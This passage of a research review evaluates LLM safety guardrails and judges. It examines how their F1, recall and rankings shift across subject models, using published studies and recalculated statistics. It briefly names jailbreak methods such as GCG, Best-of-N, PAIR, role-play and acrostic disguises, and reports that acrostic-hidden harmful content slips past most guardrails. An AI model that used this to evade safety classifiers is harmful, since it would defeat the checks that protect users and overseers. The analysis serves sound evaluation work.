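| Aegis Defensive | 31.2 | 9 | 89.3 | 5 | 16 |

Spearman's correlation summarizes these differences as a number from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). The squared differences add up to 55.5, so for nine guardrails the usual formula gives 1 − 6 × 55.5 / (9 × 80) = 0.54, or 0.53 after a correction for ties. Most of the disagreement comes from Llama Guard 2, which drops five places, and Aegis Defensive, which rises four. The two HarmBench classifiers and WildGuard do well on both models. Among the other six guardrails, the correlation is −0.2.

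Kendall's W extends the comparison to all ten subject models. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that every subject model puts the guardrails in the same order. To calculate it, add up each guardrail's ten ranks and let S be the sum of the squared deviations of those totals from their mean. With m subject models and n guardrails,

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n))

The totals range from 19.5 for each HarmBench classifier to 82 for the original Llama Guard, with a mean of 50. S is 4,835.5, which gives W = 0.806, or 0.81 after correcting for ties. W would average about 0.10 for ten random rankings, so these rankings agree strongly.

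The ranking's stability depends heavily on three guardrails, though. The two HarmBench classifiers and WildGuard take the top three places on eight of the ten subject models. The exceptions are Llama 2, where Llama Guard 2 comes third, and Starling, where Llama Guard 3 comes second. Across all ten subject models, the HarmBench classifiers and WildGuard rank below one of the other six guardrails in only 3 of 180 pairwise comparisons.

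Without those three, W falls to about 0.55. Ten of the fifteen pairs among the remaining guardrails swap order at least once. Llama Guard 2's rank varies the most, from third to eighth in the full list. It beats Aegis Defensive on seven subject models, by 8 to 40 points, and loses to it on OpenChat, Starling and Zephyr.

Ranks can exaggerate these changes, because a guardrail can drop several places over a few points of F1. If a developer used HarmBench-Mistral for all ten subject models, its F1 would be an average of 1.3 points below the best guardrail's score on each model. The largest gap would be 5.3 points, on Baichuan 2. Among the six weaker guardrails, Llama Guard 3 would be an average of 3.0 points below the best of the six, with its largest gap on Llama 2, where it trails Llama Guard 2 by 11.4. A developer choosing from those six would lose little accuracy on most subject models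 by using Llama Guard 3, but might want to test the guardrails on the model actually in use, especially if that model refuses often.

### Which gaps could be noise?

The subsets are small. The largest, from Llama 2, has 69 responses, and the three on which Llama Guard 2 scores below Aegis Defensive are the smallest, with 38, 37 and 33. The appendix lists these sizes but not how many responses in each subset are unsafe, and the paper doesn't report recall or false positive rate by subject model.

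For the smallest subsets, arithmetic can recover some of what is missing. F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + errors), where the errors are FP + FN, and all of these counts are whole numbers. With only 33 responses, a score of 94.5% must be 52/55, which means 26 caught and 3 errors, so at least 26 of Zephyr's responses were unsafe. The original Llama Guard's 72.7% must then mean 16 caught and 12 errors. Every unsafe response is either caught or counted as an error, so there were at most 28. The same reasoning gives the counts for every guardrail on Zephyr:

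| Guardrail | F1 on Zephyr | Unsafe responses caught | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench-Llama, HarmBench-Mistral and WildGuard | 94.5 | 26 | 3 |
| MD-Judge | 92.6 | 25 | 4 |
| Aegis Defensive | 89.3 | 25 | 6 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 87.7 | 25 | 7 |
| Aegis Permissive | 80.8 | 21 | 10 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 78.4 | 20 | 11 |
| Llama Guard | 72.7 | 16 | 12 |

These figures assume that the published scores cover all 33 responses and treat "unsafe" as the positive class.

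MD-Judge made one more error than the leaders, and Llama Guard 3 made one more than Aegis Defensive. These differences are too small to support a ranking. On Zephyr, the 95% margin of error is roughly ±6 points for the leaders and ±15 for the original Llama Guard. Comparisons between guardrails are somewhat more precise than these margins suggest because all nine judged the same responses, but a gap of two or three points could still easily be due to chance.

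The reversals involving Llama Guard 2 are also less certain than they appear from the scores. On Zephyr it trails Aegis Defensive by 11 F1 points, a difference of five errors. Even if the two classifiers disagreed on only those five responses, a five-to-none split would arise by chance one time in sixteen. Llama Guard 2 makes 12 errors to Aegis Defensive's 10 on OpenChat, and 11 to 10 on Starling. All three differences favor Aegis Defensive, which is some evidence of a real effect. A cautious reading is that Llama Guard 2 loses its lead on these models but does not clearly fall behind.

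Llama Guard 2's lead over Aegis Defensive on Llama 2 is harder to dismiss as luck. Aegis Defensive scored 31.2%, which means it made at least 22 errors on the 69 responses. The number of unsafe responses is uncertain, but if there were ten, Llama Guard 2 made eight errors. The ranking at the top of the Llama 2 column is much less certain. WildGuard and HarmBench-Mistral both scored 80.0%. With ten unsafe responses, those scores would have a margin of error of nearly 20 points either way, so their lead over Llama Guard 2 could easily be luck.

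This kind of noise tends to lower W because each subject model's responses are a separate sample, so chance errors change each ranking differently. The rankings of the six weaker guardrails may therefore agree more closely than the W of 0.55 suggests.

The ten models also cannot all have answered the same prompts, because their subsets differ in size. Some models may have received more of one type of attack, or more requests about one type of harm. A guardrail that is weak on malware requests would then score worse on a model that received many of them. Readers cannot tell from the table whether a lower score comes from the mix of prompts or from the model's way of writing, and larger subsets would not fix this.

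### Did prevalence change, or error rates?

A change in prevalence alone can reverse an F1 ranking, and prevalence varies enough in this dataset to matter. On the counts above, 79% to 85% of Zephyr's responses were unsafe. WildGuard's and Aegis Permissive's scores on Starling imply that 31 to 35 of its 37 responses were unsafe, or 84% to 95%. In a nearly identical version of the full set, 45% of the 596 responses were unsafe. The classifiers' scores on Llama 2 don't determine its prevalence, but they are compatible with as few as six unsafe responses out of 69.

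When unsafe responses are this prevalent, a classifier that flags every response gets a high F1. On Zephyr it would score between 88% and 92%, about the same as Aegis Defensive and better than Llama Guard 3. On Starling it would score at least 91%, and only WildGuard could have scored higher. Aegis Defensive's best result in the table is therefore weak evidence that it can tell safe responses from unsafe ones. Zephyr gave only five to seven safe responses, and Aegis Defensive wrongly flagged three to five of them.

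Prevalence could also account for almost all of Aegis Defensive's 58-point swing in F1. If 27 of Zephyr's responses were unsafe, the middle of the possible range, Aegis Defensive had a recall of 93% and a false positive rate of 67% on Zephyr. If it had the same rates on Llama 2, and ten of Llama 2's responses were unsafe, its F1 would be about 32%, close to its actual score of 31.2%. Ten is an assumption, but it is compatible with all nine scores on Llama 2.

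The assumption that error rates stay the same does not explain the leaders' scores. The HarmBench classifiers and WildGuard would score about 49% on Llama 2 with their Zephyr error rates, but they scored between 70.6% and 80.0%. To reach those scores, they would need a lower false positive rate on Llama 2's safe responses than on Zephyr's. This is plausible if many of Llama 2's safe responses were plain refusals, but the Zephyr rate is based on only six safe responses and could be far off.

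Some of the reversals can also occur without any change in error rates. Llama Guard 2 leads Llama Guard 3 by 11 points on Llama 2 and trails it by 9 on both Starling and Zephyr. Liu and colleagues report error rates on the 596-response version of the set, which pairs each response with the plain harmful request instead of the jailbreak prompt. Llama Guard 2 had a recall of 78.5% and a false positive rate of 19.3%, compared with 96.3% and 35.3% for Llama Guard 3. If these rates stay fixed, Llama Guard 3 has the higher F1 when more than about 34% of responses are unsafe, and Llama Guard 2 has the higher F1 below that. A low share of unsafe responses on Llama 2 and the high shares on Starling and Zephyr would therefore produce the reversal in the table.

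A change in prevalence alone cannot explain the reversal between Llama Guard 2 and Aegis Defensive. On Zephyr, they raised the same number of false alarms, and Aegis Defensive caught five more unsafe responses. If those rates had held on Llama 2, Aegis Defensive would have led there too, but it trailed by 40 points. Either the error rates of at least one of the two guardrails differ between the subject models, or the five extra catches on Zephyr were luck, and the paper's figures are not enough to tell which.

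### Did HarmBench's own classifiers have an advantage?

Two of the three leading guardrails were HarmBench's own classifiers, which had an advantage on this test. The 602 responses are their validation set, the data that developers check a classifier against while building it. The labels also follow HarmBench's definition of a successful attack, which the other guardrails had not learned. A guardrail with a broader definition of "unsafe" would lose points for flagging responses that its own policy forbids.

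*HarmMetric Eval* (2025) raises the same concern, noting that HarmBench's judge may have been designed specifically around the benchmark. It also reports that HarmBench's judge agreed with the labels 82.5% of the time on the same human-labelled set, and that a classifier fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B agreed more often, despite having different training data and somewhat different criteria for harm. Any advantage HarmBench's judge had was evidently too small to prevent another classifier from outperforming it.

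The evidence for a stable leader doesn't depend on the HarmBench classifiers. With both removed, WildGuard, which was not developed on this set, has the highest F1 on all ten subject models, and W for the remaining seven guardrails is 0.72. WildGuard leads Llama Guard 3 by only 1.3 points on Starling and MD-Judge by only 1.9 on Zephyr, and both gaps could be noise.

### Evidence from a larger set of responses

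A later experiment, in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), avoids both the small subsets and the unequal prompts, but it measures guardrails' consistency, not their accuracy. Eight models responded to the same 6,795 harmful queries, each accompanied by retrieved documents like those many chatbots add to a user's question. Guardrails then judged each response twice, once with the documents in the prompt and once without. The response was the same both times, so any change in verdict came from the documents.

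How often a guardrail changed its verdict depended on which model had written the response, and the pattern differed between guardrails. Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 4 changed their verdicts least often on responses from gemma-7b-it, a small Google model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, used as a guardrail, changed its verdicts most often on gemma-7b-it's responses. Sampling noise is a less likely explanation for these differences than for those in Liu and colleagues' table, because each model supplied thousands of responses. However, a guardrail can be consistently wrong, so these results do not show whether its accuracy varies in the same way.

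## Does the pattern hold for newer subject models and human labels?

Newer studies confirm that a guardrail's error rates depend on which model wrote the responses, and in one of them the ranking of two safety judges reverses between models by a wide margin. As of December 2026, though, nobody appears to have published a table like Liu and colleagues' that gives F1 or AUPRC for several guardrails on each of several newer models. Guardrail developers still mostly report one score per dataset. For example, *Safety Reconstructed* reports overall F1 scores between 82.75% and 84.91% for four of the guardrails it compares. Every guardrail's score in Liu and colleagues' table varied by more than 14 points between subject models, so a two-point gap on a pooled test is weak evidence about which guardrail would do better on a particular model.

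### Error rates with prevalence held fixed

The uneven prevalence of unsafe responses made Liu and colleagues' scores hard to interpret. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *A Coin Flip for Safety* by testing safety judges on equal numbers of safe and unsafe responses. They gave 100 harmful requests from HarmBench to four subject models: Google's Gemma-3-1B and Gemma-27B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-32B.

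They attacked each model in five ways. Direct prompting samples many responses to the plain request. GCG adds a string of characters that a search algorithm has optimised, and GCG-REINFORCE also uses a judge's feedback to guide the search. Best-of-N randomly changes characters in the prompt and samples up to 10,000 responses. In PAIR, a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt.

People then scored the responses from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the team counted 3 and above as unsafe. The team labelled 2,370 responses itself and hired labellers for another 4,272. It rechecked 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was unsafe.

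For the main comparison, Schwinn and colleagues kept 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of safe and unsafe ones from each of the 20 pairings of subject model and attack. Accuracy therefore equals balanced accuracy, (r − f + 1) / 2, for every pairing. They tested Aegis-Guard, Llama Guard 3, JailJudge and the HarmBench classifier built on Llama 2.

Under direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of Gemma-27B's. By the formula, r − f was −10 points on Llama-3.1-8B and +16 points on Gemma-27B, so the classifier flagged a larger share of Llama-3.1-8B's safe responses than of its unsafe ones. In Liu and colleagues' table, the same classifier had an F1 of at least 86% on nine of ten subject models.

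Prevalence cannot explain the 13-point gap between Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-27B, but chance might explain part of it. The 20 pairings average 137 responses each, and the 95% margin of error on a difference between two groups of that size is about 12 points. Schwinn and colleagues also picked this gap out of many results as an illustration. Averaged over judges and attacks, the smaller models' responses were only slightly harder to classify than the larger models'.

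A badly chosen threshold does not explain the low accuracy either. On Llama-3.1-8B's responses, JailJudge's AUROC, which covers all thresholds, ranged from 0.48 under GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 under GCG. Only the attack varied, so this range does not measure how much the subject model matters.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* contains some conflicting figures. Its abstract, which also appears on the paper's ICML page, gives 6,642 labels, but its list of contributions gives 6,442. The larger number is correct, because 2,370 and 4,272 add up to 6,642. The paper also swaps two percentages, describing 1,437 unsafe responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 safe ones as 22%. The counts must be the right way round, because the paper reports that each score from 1 to 5 has fewer responses than the one before, which means the two safe scores cover at least 40% of the responses.

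### Why near-chance accuracy does not describe ordinary traffic

Schwinn and colleagues had people label only the responses that another safety judge, a fine-tuned classifier called StrongREJECT, had flagged. They did this because most attacks fail, and labelling thousands of plain refusals would have used up the budget. StrongREJECT had therefore misclassified every safe response in the test, and the easy safe cases are missing.

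In an invented example, a subject model gives 100 unsafe responses and 900 safe ones, most of them short refusals. The selecting classifier flags 80 of the unsafe responses and 60 of the safe ones. Similar wording tends to confuse the judge under test, so most of its false alarms are among the same 60 safe responses.

| | All 1,000 responses | Only the 140 selected |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses the judge flags | 80 of 100 | 68 of 80 |
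| Safe responses the judge flags | 54 of 900 | 45 of 60 |
| Balanced accuracy | 87% | 55% |

The judge appears to perform well across all of the model's outputs, but it does barely better than guessing on the selected subset. An operator whose users mostly send ordinary requests will probably see results closer to those in the first column.

Selecting responses with StrongREJECT also weakens the comparison between subject models. StrongREJECT may wrongly flag long, hedged refusals from one model and harmless fiction from another, in which case the test's hard cases would differ between models. The gap between Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-27B therefore applies to the responses StrongREJECT flagged, and might be larger or smaller across all their responses.

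The labelling rule could also lower accuracy. Labellers scored a model's willingness to comply, so they counted a response as unsafe even if its instructions would never work or it gave only partial help with many caveats. A judge with a narrower definition of harm would lose accuracy on both kinds of response.

The low accuracy is still a problem for researchers who test jailbreaks, because they usually count an attack as successful if a judge flags any of its responses. An attack that samples thousands of responses will eventually produce a false alarm. In one example, Best-of-N had the highest success rate of the attacks, but the lowest after Schwinn and colleagues multiplied each rate by the judge's precision.

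Schwinn and colleagues did not measure whether the four judges ranked in the same order on every subject model, but they found that the judges tend to misclassify the same responses. On responses that exactly one of the other three judges classified correctly, each judge was right only 34% to 45% of the time. Errors that all the judges share lower all their scores without changing their ranking.

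### Stability is not accuracy

Some effects of the subject model are not shared across guardrails. The retrieval experiment in *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, described in the previous section, covered 54,179 responses and five guardrails. Three were Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4. The other two were OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, general models that the researchers prompted to act as guardrails.

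The flip rate is the share of responses on which adding five Wikipedia passages to the prompt changed a guardrail's verdict. It ranged from 5% to 15% across the guardrails and averaged 8.4%. The least stable guardrail was gpt-oss-20b.

Llama Guard 2 and 4 had low flip rates on gemma-7b-it's responses, but gpt-oss-20b had its highest flip rate on them. If these responses were simply clearer than other models', all the guardrails should have had low flip rates on them. The opposite results must therefore come from particular pairings of guardrail and subject model, which is the remainder r(g, M) in the three-part split from the first section.

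A high flip rate need not mean lower accuracy, because some changed verdicts are corrections. If a share n of the changes replaces a right verdict with a wrong one, the passages change the guardrail's accuracy by

flip rate × (1 − 2n)

The researchers checked 150 changed verdicts by hand, 30 for each guardrail, and found that 64% were changes for the worse. For gpt-oss-20b the share was 73%. Given its flip rate of 15%, this implies a loss of about 7 percentage points of accuracy. For Llama Guard 3 the share was only 33%, so the passages seem to have made it slightly more accurate, though 30 verdicts are too few to be sure.

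Accuracy cannot change by more than the flip rate, which is the share of verdicts that change. The other 54,000 or so responses have no reference labels, and the researchers did not break down the hand-checked verdicts by subject model. It is therefore unclear whether gpt-oss-20b's extra verdict changes on gemma-7b-it's responses made it less accurate on them.

### Two judges that trade places

The clearest reversal of the pattern when measured against human labels is in *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks that take two to six conversational turns. People labelled a sample of responses from five subject models, and the paper compares their labels with those of two judges, a Llama Guard model built on Llama 3.1 8B and a small OpenAI chat model with a grading prompt.

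The paper gives each judge's rate of agreement with the human labels, its FPR and its Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance. It does not give F1, but the published figures are enough to calculate it. All ten agreement rates correspond to whole numbers out of 149, and the counts used for the following table reproduce every published figure.

| Subject model | Unsafe, of 149 | Llama Guard: recall (%) | Llama Guard: FPR (%) | Llama Guard: F1 (%) | OpenAI judge: recall (%) | OpenAI judge: FPR (%) | OpenAI judge: F1 (%) |
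|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 134 | 81 | 60 | **87** | 4 | 0 | 7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 140 | 81 | 56 | **88** | 9 | 11 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 108 | 91 | 2 | **95** | 26 | 2 | 41 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 104 | 76 | 18 | 83 | 89 | 13 | **92** |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 138 | 78 | 0 | 87 | 92 | 18 | **95** |

Llama Guard has the higher F1 on the three open models, and the OpenAI judge has it on the two commercial ones. The OpenAI judge's recall ranges from 4% to 92%, and since recall does not depend on prevalence, differences in prevalence cannot be the cause. Its lead on the commercial models is also unlikely to be due to chance. On Gemini-2.5-flash-lite it made 17 errors to Llama Guard's 33, and even if the two judges never erred on the same response, a split that uneven would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. On GPT-4.1-mini it made 13 errors to Llama Guard's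 31, a split that would arise by chance about 1% of the time under the same assumption.

The OpenAI judge's lowest recalls look suspicious, though. In the human-labelled sample, it flagged 3% of the DeepSeek model's responses, 9% of Qwen3-8B's and 19% of Llama-3.1-8B's. In the benchmark's main run, it flagged 27%, 48% and 63% of the same models' responses, respectively. The paper calls the judge GPT-4o-mini in one place and GPT-4.1-mini in another, so the two runs may have used different models.

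The reversal probably holds despite this doubt. If the OpenAI judge flagged responses as often as in the main run, every flag was correct, and prevalence matched the sample, its F1 would be 46% on the DeepSeek model and 68% on Qwen3-8B, still far behind Llama Guard. On Llama-3.1-8B it would reach 93%, close to Llama Guard's 95%.

One of these judges is a general chat model, so the result does not show that the ranking of two purpose-built guardrails would reverse this sharply. *MultiBreak* also used two newer purpose-built guardrails as judges, but without human labels. Qwen3Guard flagged 75% of Qwen3-8B's responses, more than any other model's, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard flagged 43%, fewer than any other model's. A developer using Qwen3Guard would conclude that Qwen3-8B is the least safe of the five models, while one using gpt-oss-safeguard would conclude that it is the safest.

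Errors like these are a problem for benchmarks that grade models by their share of unsafe responses. The ensemble of judges in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) misses 16.4% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 37.9% of safe ones. The benchmark compares each system with a fixed reference so that errors common to all systems partly cancel, but this doesn't remove errors specific to one system. Suppose two systems each give 5% unsafe responses, and the ensemble misses 16.4% of unsafe responses from both but flags 30% of one system's safe responses and 45% of the other's. Their measured unsafe rates would be 33% and 47%.

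### Seven guardrails on four newer models

The subject models discussed so far are mostly small or date from 2025 or earlier. C-SafeQA, the Chinese dataset by Yang and colleagues that supplied the prevalences in the second section, covers four large open models from around the start of 2026: DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2.5, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B.

The team began with 269 points from an internal safety policy and wrote each as a question and as a statement, which gave 538 base queries. It then disguised these in 21 ways, such as role-play, translation and acrostics (messages hidden in the first characters of successive lines). Each subject model answered all 9,415 base and disguised queries once, with its reasoning mode off, giving 37,660 responses in total.

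Human experts checked only some of the reference labels. Three language models (DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.5) first judged each response, and a fourth, Opus-4.8, reviewed the cases where they disagreed. The experts then inspected 20% of the unanimous cases, 40% of the two-to-one splits and 80% of the three-way splits, and their decisions replaced the models'. A mistake that all three models made therefore had an 80% chance of going unchecked. The final labels are 30,116 safe, 7,079 unsafe and 465 disputed, and Yang and colleagues excluded the disputed ones from the scores.

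The table gives the pooled results for the disguised queries. Qwen3Guard appears twice, once in its strict mode and once in its loose mode.

| Guardrail | Recall (%) | FPR (%) | Precision (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | **63.5** | 12.4 | 56.2 | **59.7** |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 60.2 | 14.9 | 50.3 | 54.8 |
| MD-Judge | 46.8 | 7.7 | 60.3 | 52.7 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose | 45.4 | 6.8 | 62.6 | 52.6 |
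| Llama Guard 4 | 43.1 | 8.1 | 57.1 | 49.1 |
| NeMo Guard | 25.7 | 5.7 | 53.1 | 34.6 |
| WildGuard | 23.1 | **3.1** | **65.0** | 34.1 |
| PolyGuard | 43.5 | 68.9 | 13.7 | 20.8 |

YuFeng-XGuard misses a smaller share of unsafe responses than Qwen3Guard's strict mode and has a lower false alarm rate, so changing only the share of unsafe responses could not reverse their order. It catches more unsafe responses than MD-Judge but raises more false alarms. At these rates, MD-Judge would have the higher F1 if fewer than about 5% of responses were unsafe. WildGuard has the fewest false alarms but misses 77% of the unsafe responses. The figures exclude 625 NeMo Guard outputs and 119 WildGuard outputs that the team could not read as verdicts.

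This order differs a lot from earlier ones. WildGuard beat MD-Judge on all ten subject models in Liu and colleagues' table, but here it trails by 19 points. PolyGuard, which had the second-highest F1 among the guardrails listed from TRACE, comes last. The language, policy and attacks changed between these tests along with the subject models, so the new order can't be attributed to the subject models.

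A simpler explanation for PolyGuard's result may be that it bases its labels mostly on the prompt rather than the response. That would explain why it flagged at least 98.7% of the safe responses to three openly hostile role-play prompts but missed most of the unsafe responses to acrostic prompts, whose harmful content is hidden.

All seven guardrails missed most of the unsafe responses to acrostic queries. Their recall was between 0.7% and 13.8% when the subject model had to write an acrostic, and between 1.3% and 26.4% when it had to extract an answer from one. These two kinds of query produced 1,722 of the 7,040 unsafe responses to disguised queries. Yang and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 resisted most role-play but remained vulnerable to acrostics, while Kimi-K2.5 often produced unsafe responses to some role-play as well. Such differences could make a guardrail's recall vary between subject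 models even though the models received the same queries.

If each subject model gave the same number of unsafe acrostic responses, those responses would make up about 42% of Qwen3.5's unsafe responses and 16% of Kimi-K2.5's. A guardrail that caught 20% of the acrostic responses and 75% of the other unsafe responses would then have a recall of 52% on Qwen3.5 and 66% on Kimi-K2.5.

### What C-SafeQA's records could settle

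Yang and colleagues report how often each subject model gave unsafe responses, but they pool the subject models when they score the guardrails. According to SparkShieldLab's *C-SafeQA* dataset page, each record includes the subject model's name, the reference label and all seven guardrails' outputs. Anyone whose access request SparkShieldLab approves could therefore calculate recall, FPR and F1 for each guardrail and subject model pairing, but no such breakdown appears to be public yet.

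The table below lists the F1 scores (in percent) that the published figures predict if only prevalence differs between subject models, for comparison with the result. Each score is calculated from the guardrail's pooled recall and FPR and the subject model's prevalence on the disguised queries.

| Guardrail | Kimi-K2.5 (30.1% unsafe) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (24.9%) | MiniMax-M2.5 (13.7%) | Qwen3.5-397B (11.7%) |
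|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 66.0 | 63.2 | 52.5 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict | 61.7 | 58.6 | 47.3 | 44.1 |
| MD-Judge | 56.8 | 55.0 | 47.8 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose | 56.3 | 54.7 | 48.2 | 46.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 53.2 | 51.4 | 44.3 | 42.1 |
| NeMo Guard | 37.0 | 36.0 | 31.8 | 30.5 |
| WildGuard | 35.5 | 34.9 | 32.4 | 31.5 |
| PolyGuard | 28.6 | 24.7 | 15.0 | 13.1 |

If each guardrail had the same error rates on every subject model, YuFeng-XGuard would lead on all four. Qwen3Guard's strict mode would fall from second place on Kimi-K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 to fourth on the other two, its loose mode would rise from fourth to second, and WildGuard would overtake NeMo Guard. Any other clear reversal in the actual records, such as Llama Guard 4 beating YuFeng-XGuard on one subject model, would have to come from error rates that differ between subject models. Sampling noise would be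 a much smaller problem than in Liu and colleagues' table, because even Qwen3.5, the safest of the four models, gave about 1,000 unsafe responses to the disguised queries, enough to measure a guardrail's recall to within about three percentage points.

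## Why does accuracy change with the subject model?

No experiment has isolated why a guardrail's error rates differ between subject models. Researchers have instead changed one factor at a time, such as the model that wrote the guardrail's training data, the style of the response or the prompt that comes with it. Each change affects the accuracy of at least some guardrails. The evidence is strongest for guardrails' reliance on the prompt, and weakest for the idea that training on many models' responses makes a guardrail stable.

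### The models that wrote the training data

Liu and colleagues suggest that guardrails become unreliable across subject models when their training responses all come from one model. They report that Aegis-Guard was trained on Mistral's responses and the Llama Guard models on responses from internal Llama checkpoints, while the HarmBench classifiers and WildGuard were trained on more diverse responses. The original Llama Guard paper confirms that the first version's training responses came from internal Llama checkpoints.

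The table shows the gap between each guardrail's highest and lowest F1, calculated from the reported results. The last column excludes Llama 2, the model on which eight of the nine guardrails had their lowest F1.

| Guardrail | Source of training responses | Gap across ten subject models (points) | Gap without Llama 2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | Varied | 14.5 | 12.9 |
| Llama Guard 2 | Llama | 18.9 | 18.9 |
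| HarmBench-Mistral | Varied | 20.0 | 15.6 |
| HarmBench-Llama | Varied | 29.4 | 13.8 |
| Llama Guard | Llama | 30.2 | 20.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | Llama | 31.2 | 17.4 |
| MD-Judge | Not given | 37.0 | 18.4 |
| Aegis Permissive | Mistral | 50.0 | 27.0 |
| Aegis Defensive | Mistral | 58.1 | 29.0 |

When Llama 2 is excluded, the three guardrails with varied sources have the three smallest gaps, as the explanation predicts. When it is included, Llama Guard 2's accuracy varies less than that of either HarmBench classifier.

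MD-Judge and Aegis-Guard fit this explanation less well. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes MD-Judge's training data as several open safety datasets plus adversarial examples. The data therefore presumably includes responses from many models, yet MD-Judge's F1 varies by 37 points. The paper also notes that NVIDIA made Aegis-Guard by fine-tuning Llama Guard. Aegis-Guard's two versions have therefore learned from at least two sources of responses, yet they are the least stable of the nine.

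The comparison is also observational. The guardrails differ in base model, safety policy and amount of training data, as well as in who wrote their training responses. The three trained on responses from varied sources have the highest scores, so their scores have less room to vary. Differences in prevalence could also account for most of Aegis Defensive's gap.

A more specific prediction is that a guardrail should do best on models that resemble the source of its training data. Aegis Defensive has its four highest F1 scores on Zephyr, Starling, OpenChat and Solar, the only four subject models descended from Mistral. But unusually high shares of Zephyr's and Starling's responses were unsafe, which would raise F1 on those two models regardless of any resemblance.

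Koala and OpenChat allow a fairer comparison because similar shares of their responses were unsafe. The published scores imply 54% to 63% for Koala, which descends from Meta's first LLaMA model, and 55% to 61% for OpenChat. Aegis Defensive wrongly flagged about 80% of Koala's safe responses but only 33% to 41% of OpenChat's. The original Llama Guard caught 59% to 78% of Koala's unsafe responses but only 43% to 48% of OpenChat's. On these measures, each guardrail did better on the model closer to its training source. However, WildGuard, which was trained on varied sources, also wrongly flagged more of Koala's safe responses (at least 36%, against at most 24% of OpenChat's), so those responses may have been harder to classify. The comparison also rests on only 59 responses from Koala and 38 from OpenChat.

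### Retraining a guardrail on another model's responses

Choi and colleagues tested this more directly with their guardrail, ExpGuard, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B that specialises in finance, medicine and law. Google's Gemma-3-27B wrote the refusals in ExpGuard's training data, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 wrote the compliant answers. The researchers chose this old Mistral model because it readily complies with harmful requests. They then had a stronger model, Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, write the compliant answers instead, kept the shares of safe and unsafe labels the same, and retrained the guardrail. The table gives F1 on responses, in percent.

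| Test set | Trained on the 7B model's answers | Trained on the 24B model's answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 82.7 | 70.5 | −12.2 |
| BeaverTails | 81.8 | 78.5 | −3.3 |
| WildGuardTest | 78.3 | 75.0 | −3.3 |
| HarmBench | 85.5 | 83.2 | −2.3 |
| SafeRLHF | 64.1 | 64.1 | 0.0 |
| **Average of the public tests** | **78.5** | **74.3** | **−4.2** |
| ExpGuard's test, finance | 96.7 | 96.8 | +0.1 |
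| ExpGuard's test, medicine | 86.2 | 90.7 | +4.5 |
| ExpGuard's test, law | 92.4 | 94.8 | +2.4 |
| **ExpGuard's test, total** | **92.7** | **94.5** | **+1.8** |

Prevalence can't explain these changes, because both versions judged the same test responses. The fall on the public tests is also too large to be training noise. When Choi and colleagues trained the original version three times with different random seeds, its average on the public tests stayed between 78.5% and 78.8%. The gain on the specialist test is less certain, because scores on that test ranged from 91.4% to 93.3% across the same three runs.

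The fall, which the paper describes as slight, is about as large as the loss from building the guardrail on a 3-billion-parameter model instead of a 7-billion one, which gave a public average of 74.2%. Switching the base model from Qwen to Llama or Mistral lowered the score by at most 1.4 points.

Choi and colleagues attribute the fall to a mismatch in style. Many public tests contain responses from older or smaller models, which probably write more like the 7B model than the 24B one. The result on Aegis 2.0 may support this explanation. According to Liu and colleagues, the responses in the first Aegis dataset came from Mistral-7B-v0.1. If those in Aegis 2.0 did too, the largest fall came on the test that most resembled the original training data.

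This explanation fits ExpGuard's own test less well. The test's compliant answers seem to come from the same pipeline as the training data, and so from the 7B model. If matching the training source to the test improved accuracy, the original version should have scored higher, but the retrained one did. Choi and colleagues think the stronger model writes more realistic harmful answers on specialist topics, which would make them better training examples. Both the quality of the training responses and their resemblance to the test responses could matter.

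The experiment shows that changing which model writes the training responses can change accuracy by several points. It doesn't test whether using a variety of models helps, because each version learned its compliant answers from a single model. It also doesn't break down accuracy by subject model. Choi and colleagues kept the 7B model's answers for their main dataset to balance general and specialist performance. If their explanation is right, a developer who chooses the response-writing model based on public scores could end up with a guardrail that works better on old models than on the ones its customers run.

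### Does a guardrail do better on its own family's text?

A guardrail might also judge text from its own model family more accurately, regardless of where its training data came from. Wu and colleagues split their TRACE results by the subject model's family, which makes it possible to check this. One part contains responses from Qwen3-8B and the other from Gemma-4-E4B. Each also includes responses from an "abliterated" copy of the model, edited to suppress refusals. The table shows F1 on final responses for ten of the 18 guardrails.

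| Guardrail | Built on | Qwen3 responses (%) | Gemma 4 responses (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard 8B | Qwen3 | 86.7 | 85.0 | +1.7 |
| PolyGuard 8B | Qwen2.5 | 84.8 | 82.9 | +1.9 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Qwen3 | 83.7 | 83.6 | +0.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | GPT-OSS | 81.1 | 82.0 | −0.9 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | Llama 3.1 | 79.0 | 84.0 | −5.0 |
| WildGuard | Mistral | 69.0 | 71.5 | −2.5 |
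| Llama Guard 2 | Llama 3 | 66.6 | 58.1 | +8.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Llama 4 | 62.9 | 63.0 | −0.1 |
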